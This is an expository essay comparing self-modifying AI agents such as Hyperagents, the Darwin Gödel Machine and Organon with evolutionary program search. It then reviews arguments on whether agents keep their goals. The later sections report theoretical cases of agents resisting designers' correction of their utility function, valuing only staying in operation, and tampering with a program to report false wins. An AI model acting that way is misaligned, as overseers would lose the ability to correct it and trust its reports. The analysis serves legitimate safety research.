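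Some agents also kept a memory file, so a later version could use lessons from earlier experiments without repeating them. In one run, the notes recorded that version 55 correctly predicted 63% of decisions on research papers but rejected too many papers. Version 64 was better balanced and got 61% right. Version 66 then overcorrected for the harshness, accepting 94% of papers and getting only 52% right. The notes included a proposal to combine the strengths of versions 55 and 64.

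Zhang and colleagues ran the system five times on two tasks together, for 100 iterations each. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In reward design, it writes a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. Agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on the test tasks:

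| System | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Full system | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Starting meta agent makes every edit | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| DGM adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The full system did significantly better than the versions without an archive or with a fixed meta agent, but its lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant. On the Polyglot programming tasks, where the original DGM already worked well, the two systems made similar gains.

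The paper-review scores exaggerate how much the agents improved at judging papers. The starting agent scored zero on a yes-or-no question because its answers were not in the required format. One version that accepted 99% of papers scored 49%, so learning the format could account for roughly the first 50 percentage points of the score. The reduced systems probably scored zero because most of their runs also failed to learn the format, so those zeros are weak evidence of how well the agents could have reviewed papers after learning it.

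#### Testing the meta agent in a new field

To find out whether the hyperagents had become better editors in general, Zhang and colleagues devised a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. For 50 attempts, it is

imp@50 = S(A*) − S(A)

where A is the starting task agent, S is the score on the test tasks and A* is the best task agent that a given meta agent produces in 50 iterations. The researchers choose A* by its score on separate validation tasks, which reduces the influence of luck on the test score. The meta agent stays fixed throughout, so imp@50 measures how well it improves task agents and not how well it improves itself.

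The new field was grading solutions to mathematics Olympiad problems. The agent gives each solution 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and its score is the share of its marks that match those of human experts. The researchers took from each of the five earlier runs the version whose descendants had improved on it most, giving more weight to close descendants. They then used the record of code changes in each version's lineage to separate its two parts. Leaving out every change to the task agent produced a hyperagent with the evolved meta agent and the original task agent, and leaving out every change to the meta agent produced one with the original meta agent and the evolved task agent.

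| Transferred part | Median imp@50 | Lowest of five runs | Highest of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The transferred meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit. The worst run with it gained 0.54, while the best run with neither transferred agent gained 0.13. This is strong evidence that a lineage can inherit a better way of editing and that the improvement can carry over to an unfamiliar task. An evolved task agent can occasionally provide most of the benefit too. Of the five runs that transferred only the task agent, one gained 0.56 and the others gained at most 0.19.

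The starting agents scored zero or close to it, so part of the gain again comes from learning the output format. One evolved grader's instructions include the assumption that about 35% of solutions deserve full marks. If that is roughly right, an agent that gave every solution full marks in the correct format would score about 0.35. The transferred meta agents scored considerably higher, close to the 0.67 achieved by a grader designed by people.

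The researchers chose versions with successful descendants, so a typical version might transfer less well. The measure also counts iterations, not computing power. An evolved meta agent can make more model calls in each iteration, so some of its advantage may come from the extra calls.

#### Does the improvement continue?

The advantage was much smaller in longer runs where the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 iterations on mathematics grading, runs that began with transferred hyperagents had a median score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began with the original agent, and the difference was not statistically significant. The runs with transferred hyperagents improved faster early on, but the others largely caught up.

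In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues combined a transferred meta agent with the human-designed grader. After 200 iterations, accuracy on the full set of grading tasks rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The improvement came mostly from recognising partly correct and almost correct solutions, so the system could still refine a task agent that already used the right format.

Zhang and colleagues do not claim self-accelerating improvement. That claim would require evidence that imp@50 kept growing along a lineage, and their transfer experiments compare the original meta agent with only one later version from each run. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred iterations, possibly because the tasks and the evaluator stayed the same.

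## How self-modification differs from evolutionary search over programs

Program search, an older method, also repeatedly edits programs and tests them against a fixed evaluator. It uses variation and selection to find a program that solves an outside problem. In its basic form, the system that does the searching stays the same throughout. Because an agent is itself a program, it is not obvious that self-modification differs from program search.

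### Program search

A common test problem is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A simple answer puts 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and a 26th in the gap between four of them. The 26th circle can have a radius of at most 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.041, so the total is about 2.541. Better arrangements mix circles of different sizes and are hard to find by hand.

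In genetic programming, an early form of program search, a computer keeps a population of programs. It scores them, picks good ones and makes new programs by randomly changing pieces of their code or exchanging pieces between them. Most random changes to code make it worse or stop it from running. FunSearch, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, has a language model write the changes instead, so they are more likely to make sense. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, describe AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, as extending the method to larger programs and richer feedback.

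On the circle problem, AlphaEvolve's loop has these steps:

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. The evaluator rejects arrangements with overlaps and otherwise adds up the radii.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model writes modified versions.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs. AlphaEvolve stores the best working ones and returns to step 2.

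*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which uses AlphaEvolve to search for new mathematical constructions, compares this loop to natural selection: the model introduces variation and the evaluator measures fitness. Storing only the top programs could leave the search with many copies of one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two remedies. Island methods evolve several populations separately. MAP-Elites groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best in each group, so a short program can survive even when longer ones score higher.

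AlphaEvolve's published arrangement has a total of 2.635863. The search process that found it was not completely fixed, because AlphaEvolve can also evolve some of the instructions it gives the language model, though the packing programs did not write those instructions.

### What changes when the program is an agent

A packing program plays no part in writing its successors. A good one gives the language model better code to start from, but the model edits no better than before. A self-modifying agent edits its own code when the outer loop picks it as a parent, so one change can improve or damage both its answers and its later edits. This affects the transmission term of the Price equation, which depends on how the editor tends to change the parent programs. A fixed editor's tendencies stay the same for the whole run, but self-modifying agents can inherit different ones, and selection can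 then favour some over others.

The two kinds of program also differ in what they do outside the search. A packing program outputs 26 positions and radii, then stops. An agent can run commands, change files and leave notes, and these actions may affect later versions even if nobody intended them as modifications. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) take such actions only while solving test problems or editing code, and the outer loop tests each change before building on it. Robol and Giorgini's belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent rewrites its goals while delivering parcels, so a bad change takes effect in the middle of a job.

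In program search, a person writes the standard of success, which can be difficult even for a well-understood problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. The results helped them clarify what they wanted, but they made every change to the standard themselves. People also set the standard for most self-modifying agents, usually a benchmark. Other agents may be judged by standards such as their existing goals or their survival, which have no counterpart in a search for circle packings.

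An agent's prompt often contains goals, so an edit can change what the agent tries to do while the benchmark stays the same. A program that packs circles into a square has no goals that an edit could change, and nothing in its code needs to represent the aim of fitting the circles in.

A broken packing program does little harm because it scores zero and the searcher tries again. An agent that breaks its own editor, however, may be unable to undo the damage. The DGM's outer loop guards against this by discarding children that can no longer edit code and returning to older versions. These safeguards don't catch an editor that still runs but makes bad decisions.

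### Organon: a search agent that revises its own search

Organon, which researchers at Huawei presented in October 2026, combines self-modification with evolutionary search over programs. A single agent searches for programs much as AlphaEvolve does, but between batches of attempts it can change how it searches. It can revise how it picks parents, which programs it keeps, what it records and how it diagnoses problems. It can also revise the instructions for the helper agents that write the candidate programs. The official evaluator and the budget of 100 candidates per task stay fixed.

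In the circle-packing run, the starting program scored 0.96, and the first eight candidates raised the best score to 2.615 before the agent revised anything. Later the search stalled at about 2.629 for 17 attempts. When the agent reran its best program, the scores varied slightly because the program's output depended on elapsed time. The search had been storing only programs, so it could not reliably reproduce its best arrangement. The agent began storing the arrangement itself, as 26 centres and radii, and gave it to every worker to build on. The score then rose to 2.6353.

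Only 1% of the total gain came after the first revision, but this may understate how useful the revisions were, because the early gains were easy. The later gains covered 97% of the distance from 2.6153 to 2.635987, the best score in the comparison. EvoX, which can revise only certain parts of its search, achieved that score. ShinkaEvolve, which also adapts only some parts, reached 2.635983, and OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, reached 2.630188. All four systems used the same language model and candidate limit, so the freedom to revise everything gave Organon no advantage on this problem.

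Organon had the highest score on all ten programming-contest tasks, and its average was 20.5% above that of EvoX, the next best system. It is uncertain whether self-revision explains this lead. Across all 21 of Ahmed and colleagues' tasks, the agent first revised itself after a median of four candidates, and on 14 of them at least 70% of the improvement came after that first revision. But nearly the whole run comes after the fourth candidate, so much of the improvement would fall there even if the revisions did nothing. Ahmed and colleagues analysed one run per task and did not test the same agent with revisions turned off. They also matched the systems by number of candidates, not by amount of computation, and Organon sometimes used extra model calls to repair a program before its official test.

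The runs contain several examples of a searcher harming itself without crashing:

- On one task, a new rule for deciding which programs to keep had the order backwards. It kept the five weakest and dropped the strongest.
- On another, a check for harmful edits never raised an alarm, because it counted unfinished answers as finished.
- On a third, 28 of 32 workers received instructions to repair a program, although the agent had intended a mixture of repairs and new ideas.

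The agent found these faults, which scores alone would not have revealed, by comparing each component's recorded behavior with its intended behavior. When the agent withdraws a faulty component, the previous one takes over and the search history is kept. It withdrew or reversed at least one revision in 12 of the 21 runs. A fixed searcher can also contain bugs, but people can test it before the run, and it cannot acquire new ones during the run.

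The agent also changed the standards it worked by. On one task, four independently built programs gave identical results on 50 test cases and 250 further ones. The agent concluded that the score could not go any higher and began to rank equally good programs by simplicity, although the official evaluator had not changed.

### Hard cases

In ADAS (*Automated Design of Agentic Systems*), a system by Hu, Lu and Clune, one fixed agent designs others. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues reproduced this approach in the experiment where the starting meta agent made every edit. In their pseudocode, a hyperagent makes a child with a′ = a.Modify(a, 𝒜), where a is the parent and 𝒜 the archive. The ADAS version uses a′ = a⁰.Modify(a, 𝒜), where a⁰ is the starting agent. Although the children are agents and may contain improved editing code, ADAS is program search because the outer loop never uses them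 as editors.

An agent that repeatedly rewrites a packing program is also doing program search if its own instructions, tools and memory stay the same. If it saves notes and reads them before later attempts, it has modified itself slightly.

Instead of modifying itself, a searcher can also be modified by a separate agent. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEvo, in which a meta-agent edits the search procedure, or the goals and tools of an agent that runs the search. The meta-agent stays the same and cannot alter the evaluator. On three optimisation problems, including packing 26 circles, AEvo matched or beat four other systems, among them Hyperagents and OpenEvolve. The comparison used the best of three runs and gave each system the same number of iterations. It shows that an unchanging editor can compete with self-editing over short runs, but does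 not test whether self-editing would do better over longer ones.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes HADA, a system with two agents and an archive of optimizers, which are programs that look for the best solution to numerical problems. In each of 100 steps, a hyper agent edits its own instructions and those of a task agent, and the task agent then edits an optimizer. The outer loop picks optimizers from the archive by a rule similar to the DGM's. In the published algorithm, each pair of agents replaces the previous pair, so going back to an earlier optimizer does not bring back the agents that wrote it. The agents modify themselves, but selection acts only on the optimizers, so if the hyper agent becomes a worse editor, the outer loop cannot choose a better one instead.

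| System | What changes | Does the editor change? | What selection compares | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Agents that solve tasks | No | Agents | Program search |
| Agent improving a packing program | The packing program | No | Packing programs | Program search |
| AEvo | Solutions and the search procedure | No, the meta-agent is fixed | Solutions | Program search with an adjustable searcher |
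| HADA | An optimizer and two agents | Yes | Optimizers | Self-modifying agents doing program search |
| Organon | Solutions and the agent's own search | Yes | Solutions | A self-modifying agent doing program search |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Yes, apart from the diagnosis of failures | Agents | Self-modification with selection among agents |
| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent | Yes | Agents | Self-modification with selection among agents |
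| BDI prototype | Rules, goals and actions | No, the module that writes changes is fixed | Behaviours inside one agent | Self-modification by a fixed part of the agent |

The BDI prototype shows that an agent can modify itself without changing the part that makes the modifications. Its evolution module is part of the agent but does not rewrite itself, so a new goal cannot make the module better at writing goals. HADA and Organon differ from the DGM in that they have no selection among agents. Their optimizers or solutions form an evolving population, but only one state of the agent exists at a time.

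### The case for calling it all program search

Someone might object that self-modification under a fixed benchmark is only program search in which the programs are agents. Let f(x) be the score of program x. A packing search looks for a program with a high f(x), and so does the DGM, where f(x) is the share of programming problems that agent x solves. Self-editing also fits this description. Program search needs a fixed rule for turning a parent into a child, and "run the parent on a copy of its own code" is such a rule. It is the same for every parent, even though different parents produce different edits.

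The objection is mathematically correct. It is also useful in practice, because self-modifying agents share familiar problems of program search, such as lucky scores and programs that fit the test cases too closely. The objection still applies when developers make more of the system editable. Zhang and colleagues write in *Hyperagents* that every working system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware, execution environment or objective. Making the editing procedure editable moves that boundary outwards but does not remove it.

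The DGM's published results further support the objection. Rong He's simulations reproduced its scores from undirected edits and selection, and self-editing seemed to help mainly by producing more working child agents. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents from a DGM adapted by hand to paper review and robot rewards had become better editors in general. They used one agent from each of five runs to improve agents that grade mathematics. After 50 iterations the median gain was zero, the same as with the starting agent. The agents had improved at their own tasks but, like a good circle-packing program, were of little use in a search on a different problem.

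The best evidence that self-modification differs from program search is that the evolved meta agents from *Hyperagents* greatly improved an unmodified task agent on the same grading problem. The search had therefore produced better searchers as well as better solutions. A packing program, however high its score, has no comparable ability to apply to other problems. One can still call the *Hyperagents* process program search, but that label leaves out the improvement in the searchers, which is the result that most needs explaining.

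The objection is weakest for traits that the benchmark does not measure. A packing program may contain useless lines that do not affect its score, and these are harmless. An agent may also score just as well without its rule against deleting files, but it can then do real damage. Treating the DGM as a program search is often enough to predict benchmark scores, but predicting how its agents will behave elsewhere requires separate tests of that behaviour.

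### Novelty and learnability

Developers describe systems of both kinds as open-ended. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give the word an exact meaning that depends on an observer. The system produces a series of artifacts, X₁, X₂ and so on, which could be packing programs or versions of an agent. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts a later one, X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E is an average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable:

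- **Novel:** for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stopped learning at time t, there would always be something still harder to predict further ahead.
- **Learnable:** for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

Random static on a television soon stops being novel, because the observer learns how it is distributed and later pictures are then no harder to predict than earlier ones. If the television keeps switching between unrelated channels, each change surprises the observer, but the earlier channels do not help predict the next one, so the series is not learnable.

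The observer's loss determines which features of an artifact matter, and Hughes and colleagues require the observer to choose it before knowing anything about the system. They also allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time, as with AdA, an agent that learned to solve a huge variety of tasks in a simulated 3D world. Its new abilities kept surprising human observers for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. An agent also stops being open-ended for human observers if its code becomes too complicated for them to learn anything from.

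The formulas do not require the artifacts to be useful. Suppose a system outputs numbers that scatter more and more widely around an unknown average. An observer who measures loss by squared error finds later numbers harder to predict, so the series is novel. If the observer gives noisier numbers less weight, each number also slightly improves the estimate of the average, so the series is learnable. The system meets both conditions even though it produces only increasingly noisy numbers. A loss that measured only worthwhile features would exclude this case, but then the choice of loss would largely determine what meets the definition.

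### Exploratory, expansive and transformational novelty

Taylor (2019), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, classifies open-endedness by how much a novelty forces an observer to revise their description of the system. The observer starts with a model, which describes the things the system contains, and a meta-model, which holds the general concepts for building such descriptions. Taylor uses simulated creatures as examples:

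- An **exploratory** novelty fits the existing model, such as a creature with limbs of a new length.
- An **expansive** novelty requires a new model but no new concepts, such as walking on legs in a world where creatures had only slithered. Both are ways of moving over the ground.
- A **transformational** novelty requires a new concept, such as flight in a world where creatures had only moved over the ground.

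Each kind of novelty has its own form of open-endedness, which is the ongoing production of such novelties. Taylor counts only adaptive novelties, so a change that doesn't affect success does not qualify.

Taylor also explains that if individuals do not interact, and the rules for evaluating and reproducing them never change, the population climbs to a local optimum, where every available change makes things worse, and stays there. Individuals that can change how they produce variants, as hyperagents can, may get past that point. But the process still stops once every individual has reached the best possible score. It can continue only if the evaluation keeps changing, for instance because competitors improve.

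Even a changing evaluation sustains only exploratory novelties. According to Taylor, the other two kinds of novelty depend on what individuals are made of and what their world contains. They are more likely when parts can combine to do something that none of them does alone. Code has this property, since a few simple functions can form a new algorithm. Self-modifying agents therefore have suitable building blocks, but most work on a short list of tasks in a closed test environment.

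### Applying the definitions

The circle problem cannot stay open-ended for an observer who cares only about the score. The circles' combined area is at most 1, so the sum of their 26 radii cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.877. Each new arrangement only changes the values of the same 78 numbers (two coordinates and a radius for each circle), so the novelty is exploratory. The programs that produce the arrangements can differ in more interesting ways, but the evaluator rewards those differences only if they increase the sum of the radii.

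ADAS, the DGM and Hyperagents have a similar limit on their scores, because no agent can solve more than 100% of its test tasks. Their code can vary much more than an arrangement of circles, and how novel the code seems depends partly on the observer's starting model. The DGM's tool for replacing single passages is exploratory if the observer's model already includes editing tools with different features, but expansive if it includes only a tool that overwrites whole files. The memory that some hyperagents developed might be transformational for an observer with no concept of one version of an agent leaving lessons for another. These are individual novelties from short runs, and open-endedness of any kind would require such novelties to keep appearing.

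Organon's switch from storing programs to storing the arrangement itself was arguably expansive, because it added a new kind of record to the search. But the run ended after 100 candidates, and Organon does not yet carry what it learns from one task to the next. The BDI prototype can add goals that its designers did not write, but its small delivery world may offer few worthwhile ones. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places self-evolving agents on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended systems. All the systems compared here fall between those two ends.

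New text alone is weak evidence of open-endedness. Suppose a model rewords its own prompt for 101 rounds, and all the prompts lead to the same behaviour. An observer predicting the exact words may find something new in every round, while one predicting how well the model does its tasks will find nothing new. By Taylor's standard, such a run would not even be exploratory, because the rewording brings no advantage. The only way to find out whether the prompts change the model's behaviour is to test it with each one.

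## Whether an agent would choose to keep its goals

An agent that edits itself can rewrite its goals along with its code, so whether those goals last may depend on what the agent would choose. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost every sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its goals from change.

### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro describes an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. His argument runs as follows:

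1. An agent chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its present goals.
2. Changing its goals is one of the actions it can take.
3. A future version with different goals will usually serve the present goals worse than a version that still has them.
4. The agent will therefore usually refuse the change.

In a common thought experiment, described in *Preference stability*, an article on the forum LessWrong, someone offers Gandhi a pill that makes people want to kill. He knows what it does and refuses it, because he expects that he would then murder people, which he now regards as bad. He might be content after taking it, but this does not count in its favour, because he judges the pill by his current values.

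The argument covers only final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. A delivery agent whose final goal is to please its customers can switch from counting parcels to counting their value without changing that goal.

Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* used decision theory to examine what agents with randomly selected desires would tend to do. According to Clark's summary in *The Veto Variable* (2026), such agents are biased towards preserving their desires, but they are not guaranteed to do so, and the strength of the bias is disputed.

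### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. In their model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent picks the action with the highest expected value of

u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …

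where h₁, h₂ and so on are the histories of events up to each future step, u rates a history between 0 and 1, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight.

This formula can mean different things for an agent that can change itself. The agent might rate a future step with its present utility function or with the one it will have by then. It might also predict its later actions correctly, or assume that it will go on acting as it does now. Everitt and colleagues use these differences to define three kinds of agent, which they illustrate with a chess program. The program receives a reward for winning, but a bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

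Suppose ten games remain, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and later games count as much as earlier ones. If the program kept its present goal, it would win six games. If it used the bug, it would have no reason to play well and would win one.

| Agent | Utility function used to rate the future | Predicted play after a change | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
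| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | As good as now | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | As good as now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Careless | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal because every game will then count as 1, whether it wins or loses. It would do so even if it correctly predicted that it would then play carelessly, since the total would still be 10. Everitt and colleagues say that, in the worst case, such an agent would afterwards care only about staying in operation.

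The ignorant agent has no reason to make or avoid the change, so it may damage its goal by accident while doing something else. A coding agent makes much the same mistake if it shortens its own instructions without considering that it will later follow the shortened version.

Only the realistic agent would choose to keep its goals. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first version of such an agent acts optimally, every later version will also act optimally, as judged by the original utility function. A version that acts optimally will not pick a successor that would act worse in any situation that might arise, because picking that successor would itself be a worse choice. The successor therefore also acts optimally, and the same reasoning applies to its own successor. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

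Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already described an agent that would not modify its utility function, but the paper assumed that the agent changes itself only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption, so their result holds even if the agent chooses at random between equally good options.

The theorem does not rule out every kind of cheating. A realistic chess agent whose goal is a high reward might keep its utility function but alter the chess program to report false wins.

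### Does giving up a goal defeat it?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires agents to take suitable means to the goals they have. An agent that abandons a goal will fail to achieve it, but by then the agent no longer has that goal, so it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has. Southan and colleagues do not predict that agents will abandon their goals.

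In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and the wall will stay unfinished. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is rejecting something necessary for it. Southan and colleagues reply that the usual rule about taking the necessary means to a goal does not apply to keeping the goal itself.

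The disagreement is largely about what it means to have a goal. Marian's choice defeats her goal if she wants the wall to be blue whatever she may want tomorrow, but not if the goal applies only for as long as she has it. Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not depend on settling this question, because it specifies how the agent calculates. An agent that rates the whole future by its present utility function will press the button, whether or not rationality requires it to. The objection therefore weakens the claim that all rational agents preserve their goals, but not the prediction about realistic agents.

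### Agents without a coherent goal

An agent may not have a single utility function for judging a change. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about his paper, Omohundro gives the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could keep travelling in circles, using up its resources without ending up anywhere better. Omohundro expects self-improving agents to remove such inconsistencies, partly because competitors could exploit them. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit it loses little by being inconsistent and saves the effort of correcting itself.

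An agent with inconsistent goals can still have a reason to reject some changes to them, because its goals are open to change mainly where they conflict. The traveller's preferences cannot settle which of the three cities is best, but if it prefers all of them to the middle of the ocean, it has a reason to reject the goal of going to the middle of the ocean.

An agent built on a foundation model is likely to have conflicting goals, because its instructions, memory and training may each favour something different. Omohundro expects self-improving agents to state their goals explicitly so that later versions can preserve them. But an agent that has never had to weigh speed against accuracy must choose a balance between them when it writes its goals down. Its existing goals may not determine that choice, so writing them down could change them even if the agent is trying to preserve them.

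An agent's preferences can also be incomplete. It might prefer neither of two outcomes without regarding them as equally good, so it would still have no preference if one were slightly improved. If keeping a goal and changing it are two such options, the agent has no reason to resist the change. Clark's argument that agents have an incentive to weaken human control over their goals assumes complete preferences. Clark notes that the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents that accept shutdown works by deliberately making their preferences incomplete.

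### Uncertainty about the right goal

An agent may also suspect that its goals are mistaken. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that its user wants short reports rather than long ones. If it permanently adopts the goal of writing short reports, it has a 70% chance of satisfying the user, but if it leaves the question open and asks, the chance is close to 100%. The assistant should therefore welcome a correction. Clark accepts that agents uncertain of their objectives would rather defer to people than escape their control, if the agents judge their own uncertainty accurately and the people are reasonably rational.

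The assistant in this example still has a fixed goal, satisfying the user, and is uncertain only about what that involves. It would have the usual reason to refuse an edit that made it stop caring about the user. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning instead changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns, because further learning would only make its choices worse by its current utility function. Similarly, it will resist its designers' attempts to fix errors in its original utility function.

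Bostrom observes that people often let their goals change. Someone who does not currently care much for children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. That person may already want to become a parent who loves their child, in which case the new goal fulfils an old one. Bostrom also suggests that people often let their values drift because they do not know exactly what those values are.

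### Gains from adopting other goals

An agent can sometimes best serve its present goals by replacing them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe an agent that promises to reward a person, Alice, if she treats it well. Once she has, the agent would gain nothing more by rewarding her. Alice foresees this, so she does not believe the promise and treats the agent badly.

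For instance, suppose that Alice's cooperation would gain 10 paperclips for an agent that wants only paperclips, and that rewarding her would leave it with 3 fewer. Alice won't cooperate unless she believes the agent's promise to reward her. If the agent visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise would be worse than losing 3 paperclips, Alice cooperates, the agent rewards her, and it ends up 7 paperclips ahead by its original standard. Miller and colleagues conclude that most such changes will occur under three conditions: the agent expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals.

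A comment on a LessWrong post by erratio describes a case in which two agents have reason to exchange goals, even without promises or threats. Alex is a talented painter who cares only about how much good music exists, and Beth is a talented composer who cares only about good paintings. If they exchange goals, Alex will want to paint and Beth will want to compose, so there will be more of what each originally valued. A reliable contract could have the same result, so exchanging goals is most useful to agents that cannot otherwise trust each other.

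Omohundro allows for two further exceptions, which he considers unlikely in practice. An agent's utility function might refer to its own contents, or it might take up so much storage that deleting a rarely used part would be worthwhile.

These cases are exceptions to the premise that a successor with different goals will serve the present ones worse, but they are consistent with the premise that agents judge changes by their present goals. After the change, the agent judges by its new goals and has the usual reason to protect them. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a former paperclip maximiser that has come to care about people searches its own code for a hidden mechanism that might turn it back.

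### Mistakes about what an edit does

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent knows how each edit will affect it. Gandhi can refuse the pill only if he knows what it does. Real editors predict these effects poorly. The one Lin and colleagues tested did not predict most of the damage its edits caused. A changed goal may be even harder to notice than a failed task.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculated how much harm small errors could do. They considered an agent whose initial choice is at most ε worse than the best one available, counting all its future effects. After t − 1 steps of possible self-modification, the expected loss from then on, by the original utility function, can be as large as

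min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

The second expression is the most the agent could lose, since it is the total for an agent that gets a utility of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9 this maximum is 10, and with ε = 0.1 the possible loss grows as follows:

| Steps of possible self-modification | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 2.36 |
| 44 | 10 (everything) |

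The loss can grow because the agent gives little weight to the distant future. When the agent makes its first choice, a loss of 2.36 that begins 30 steps later counts as only 2.36 × 0.9³⁰, or 0.1. The agent therefore calculates that accepting a successor that will behave badly at that point is only a small error. A similar agent that could not modify itself would stay within 0.1 of the best choice throughout.

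Other kinds of imperfection do not get worse with time in this model. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 0.2 of the possible 10, however long it runs. This is because it never makes a change that is worse by its own slightly mistaken standard. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs about its surroundings also has a limited loss, although the limit is higher. The beliefs in the model concern the environment and not the agent's code, so an agent that misjudges its own edits is more like the imperfect optimiser, whose losses can grow.

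These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. Their analysis also leaves out people who might notice the deterioration and correct it. But the result shows that being almost perfectly rational does not guarantee that an agent's goals will survive.

### An agent's choice and a lineage's course

Even if every version of an agent would refuse to change its goals, the goals of a lineage can still change, because an edit can alter a goal by accident. Omohundro mentions that "some mutation" might turn an agent that loves books into one that burns them. He gives this as a reason for agents to guard their goals, but if the mutated version scores better than its parent, selection will favour it.

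In a hypothetical population, every version would refuse to change its goal on purpose, but editing accidentally changes the goal in 1% of children whose parents still have the original. No later edit restores it. Versions with the original goal leave one child each, and each generation replaces the one before. The share of versions with a changed goal then depends on how many children those versions leave:

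| Generations | 20% fewer children | The same number | 20% more children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 10% | 22% |
| 20 | 5% | 18% | 69% |
| 30 | 5% | 26% | 94% |

The versions have the same preferences in all three columns. When the changed goal leads to fewer children, selection keeps it rare, and would do so even if the agents did not care about their goals at all. When the changed goal leads to more children, it takes over even though no version chose it, just as none of Bailey's simulated animals decided to value coins less.

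Agents could make accidental goal changes rarer by checking their children's goals. If checking lowered the rate from 1% to 0.1%, but versions with the changed goal left 20% more children, those versions would still make up 55% of the population after 30 generations and 88% after 40. In the Price equation, checking reduces the change due to transmission but does not remove the covariance between the goal and the number of children.

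Goal preservation can also make an accidental change of goal permanent. If someone forced Gandhi to take the pill, he would then refuse an antidote, for the same reason he had refused the pill. A version whose goal has changed by accident will likewise protect the new goal when it edits its children.

Goals can also drift through small changes that each version accepts. In a variant of the thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only slightly less opposed to murder. He might accept and give the money to charity. Each later offer would then be slightly easier to accept than the one before. If he foresaw the whole series, he could refuse the first pill or find a way to bind himself to stop at a certain point. A version in an archive has less control, because it edits only its own children and cannot bind their descendants unless the outer loop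 enforces the limit.

Miller and colleagues expect intense competition to have a similar effect. In their story, each agent can gain a slight advantage by replacing a little of its original goal with one that helps it influence its rivals. The survivors end up with almost the same goals, and the former paperclip maximiser gives paperclips only a small percentage of the weight. These agents choose their changes, but selection could produce the same outcome from accidental changes if agents with more competitive goals survived more often.

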